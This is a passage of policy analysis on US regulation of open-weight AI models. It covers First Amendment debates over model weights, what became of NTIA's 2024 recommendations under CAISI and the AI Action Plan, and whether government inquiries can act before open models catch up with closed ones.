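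Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, replies that Bernstein's case supports much less than this. The appeals court protected his source code because cryptographers use such code to explain ideas to one another, and it expressly left object code out of its ruling. It then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government settled. Other courts have followed the reasoning on source code, but code that counts as speech can still be restricted. In 2001 an appeals court accepted that a program for defeating DVD copy protection was speech and still upheld a ban on distributing it.

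Rozenshtein argues that model weights are not speech because people don't use them to talk to each other. The weights are billions of numbers, and even an expert learns little from reading them. He borrows law professor Orin Kerr's example of a padlock, which is not speech even though handing it to someone may be the best way to teach them how it works. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that an automated training process, not a person, produces the weights. In *Securing the Weights*, Trevino and Nikolich (2026) also treat sharing weights as conduct, and distinguish it from a model's answers, which people may have a right to receive.

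Barthold (2026) argues in *AI + 1A* that the First Amendment protects AI outputs, because Americans have a right to receive information and because companies make expressive choices when they select training data and shape guardrails. If so, a ban on a model's weights might violate the rights of people who want to read its outputs. Rozenshtein accepts this possibility but says most people don't need the weights because they use models that someone else runs. His answer is weaker for someone who wants a model that no company will host. Barthold's point about guardrails might also help people who remove them, since they too are choosing how a model should respond.

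The closest recent ruling concerns a New Jersey law that makes it a crime to give unlicensed people in the state computer files for 3D-printing firearms. In February 2026, the Third Circuit held in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use. This helps Rozenshtein's side, but the court did not decide that the gun files were unprotected. It dismissed the case because the plaintiffs had not explained enough about what their files were and how people used them. A developer of open weights could try to give a fuller explanation, for example by showing that researchers share weights to communicate scientific results.

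The plaintiffs have asked the Supreme Court to take the case. Defense Distributed (2026) argues that appeals courts disagree about whether code needs some extra sign of expressiveness before the First Amendment covers it. New Jersey initially declined to respond, but the Court asked it to, and the state opposed the petition on November 25, according to the docket for *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport, Attorney General of New Jersey* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2026). If the justices take the case, their ruling in this dispute over plastic pistols could decide how courts treat AI weights.

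Rozenshtein has the better argument about the weights themselves, because their main use is to make a machine do something. The free-speech objection is stronger against a law that tells developers which subjects a model must refuse to discuss. NTIA noted that a restriction based on a non-expressive trait, such as a model's demonstrated ability to evade human control, would face fewer legal challenges. A law that delays the release of any model able to break into a hospital's network by itself would therefore be easier to defend than one that bans models for giving offensive or dangerous answers.

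### What became of NTIA's recommendations

President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI on January 20, 2025, less than six months after NTIA published its report. This ended the order's requirement that companies building the most powerful models report their safety tests, which NTIA had cited as an example of the evidence-gathering it wanted. NTIA's own recommendations had never been binding, so they didn't need to be formally repealed.

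The new administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, supported open models. It let developers decide whether to publish weights and promised them a favourable environment. It also directed NTIA to bring people together to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models. NTIA had earlier recommended monitoring open models and preparing for possible restrictions, and was now meant to promote them. It had also recommended supporting them, but the plan's support was much stronger.

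The monitoring continued in a different form. NTIA had counted on the US AI Safety Institute, set up within NIST under Biden, to test leading models before and after release. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and made competitiveness and national security a larger part of its mission. The Action Plan then directed CAISI to evaluate advanced models for national security risks.

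CAISI still lacked some basic resources. In February 2026, 19 months after NTIA's report, NIST published a notice asking which companies could host open-weight models for the tests. Hansen reports that companies had until March 10 to reply, and that NIST hoped to award a contract by the fiscal year's third quarter, which ended in June. The notice was market research and did not commit the government to buying anything. CAISI nevertheless tested GLM-5.2 quickly that summer.

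In March 2026, CAISI also agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, evaluate AI before agencies use it, according to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*. These evaluations could protect agencies from a badly made model, but they don't affect what a developer publishes for everyone else.

| What NTIA recommended | Position by early December 2026 | Result |
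|---|---|---|
| Leave open weights unrestricted for now | No federal rule stops American developers from publishing them | Done |
| Support open models | The Action Plan backs them, and the Energy Department is helping to build some | Done |
| Test leading models | CAISI tests them, but needs developers' consent for closed ones | Partly done |
| Track the gap between open and closed models | CAISI compares particular models, and Britain's AISI estimates the gap in months | Partly done |
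| Work with other countries | CAISI runs joint tests with AISI, but there are no agreed limits on release | Partly done |
| Require audits of some closed models where the law allows | The White House review and CAISI's agreements are voluntary | Dropped |
| Decide which models need tests before developers publish the weights | The White House framework exempts open-weight models | Dropped |
| Keep a file of risks, each with thresholds and planned responses | No public version exists | Apparently dropped |

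The two completed items were the easiest, since one required no action and the other was popular with industry. The Energy Department's programme goes beyond encouragement. Its first open-weight model, Genesis-Science-1, is a joint project with the AI company Arcee, and the department invites outsiders to contribute about every three months, according to *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models* (Bennet, 2026). The programme covers biology as well as physics and energy, and NTIA particularly wanted research into biological risks, so the dropped recommendation on tests before release would be useful here.

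The dropped items would have prepared the government to act. The government's nearest equivalent to NTIA's file of risks is the National Security Agency's classified benchmark, which covers only hacking. Officials may have other thresholds that they keep secret, but developers cannot plan around limits they don't know about.

Even where the government did what NTIA recommended, it might have done so without the inquiry. The AI Safety Institute already existed when NTIA's report came out, and the Action Plan came from an administration that had rejected the executive order that called for the report.

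Congress did pass a law on the harm for which NTIA had the best evidence. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. This resembles NTIA's advice to consider better content moderation and help for victims, but Senator Ted Cruz had introduced the first version in June 2024, a month before NTIA's report. The law applies whatever model made the image, and it puts no duty on developers who publish weights.

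### Can inquiries keep up with the models?

An inquiry into a dangerous ability is most useful if it finishes before an open-weight model has that ability. AISI estimated in 2026 that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on cyberattack skills. In a broader comparison, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had lagged the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, a figure Mahmood (2026) cited in April testimony to the House Select Committee on China.

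The table is based on a hypothetical case in which each inquiry began on the day a closed model first showed a dangerous skill, and an open model matched it four to seven months later.

| Inquiry | Start and report | Time taken | Report compared with the open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTIA | October 30, 2023, to July 30, 2024 | 9 months | 2 to 5 months late |
| House investigation | April 29 to November 20, 2026 | Almost 7 months | Between nine days early and almost 3 months late |
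| Commons committee | October 13 to November 18, 2026 | 5 weeks | About 3 to 6 months early |

The Commons figure of five weeks is counted from the hearing, but the committee had sent its questions to companies three weeks earlier, so the work took at least eight weeks. The work was also different in kind. The MPs used witnesses and existing evidence to identify gaps in the law, while NTIA had to consult the public and write a long analysis of risks and benefits, and the House committees had to get information out of individual companies. Five weeks is enough time to find out that no law covers a release, but not to run a careful trial of whether an altered model helps people make a weapon.

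After an inquiry reports, a binding rule would still take months. The British government's reply is due about three months after the hearing, which would use up most of a four-month lead before ministers had agreed to draft a bill. An American regulation would take longer, nine months if Commerce needed three to draft a rule and get it through the White House, two for comments, three to answer them and one before the rule took effect. This estimate is optimistic and assumes that Commerce already has the legal power and that no court suspends the rule.

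Governments can avoid much of this delay by passing the law before a dangerous model appears. The slow parts, such as defining the danger, giving someone the power to act and settling how companies can appeal, can be done without knowing which model will meet the definition. Officials then only have to test each new model and apply the rule. NTIA's plan for agreed thresholds would have covered some of this preparation, and the EU's AI Act covers more.

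Governments can test a model quickly enough to act before its weights are published. CAISI and AISI published their results on Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot planned to publish the weights. If Moonshot had been a British company, and Britain had already had the regulator that the Commons committee wants, officials would have had four days to order a delay. That is little time, but a law could give them longer by requiring developers to hand over a model some weeks before release.

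Legal powers have no effect until officials use them, which can take a long time. DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 with its open-weight model R1, and the Defense Information Systems Agency banned the company's technology that same month, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems*. DHS issued its own order 18 months later, under a law that had been in force since long before January 2025.
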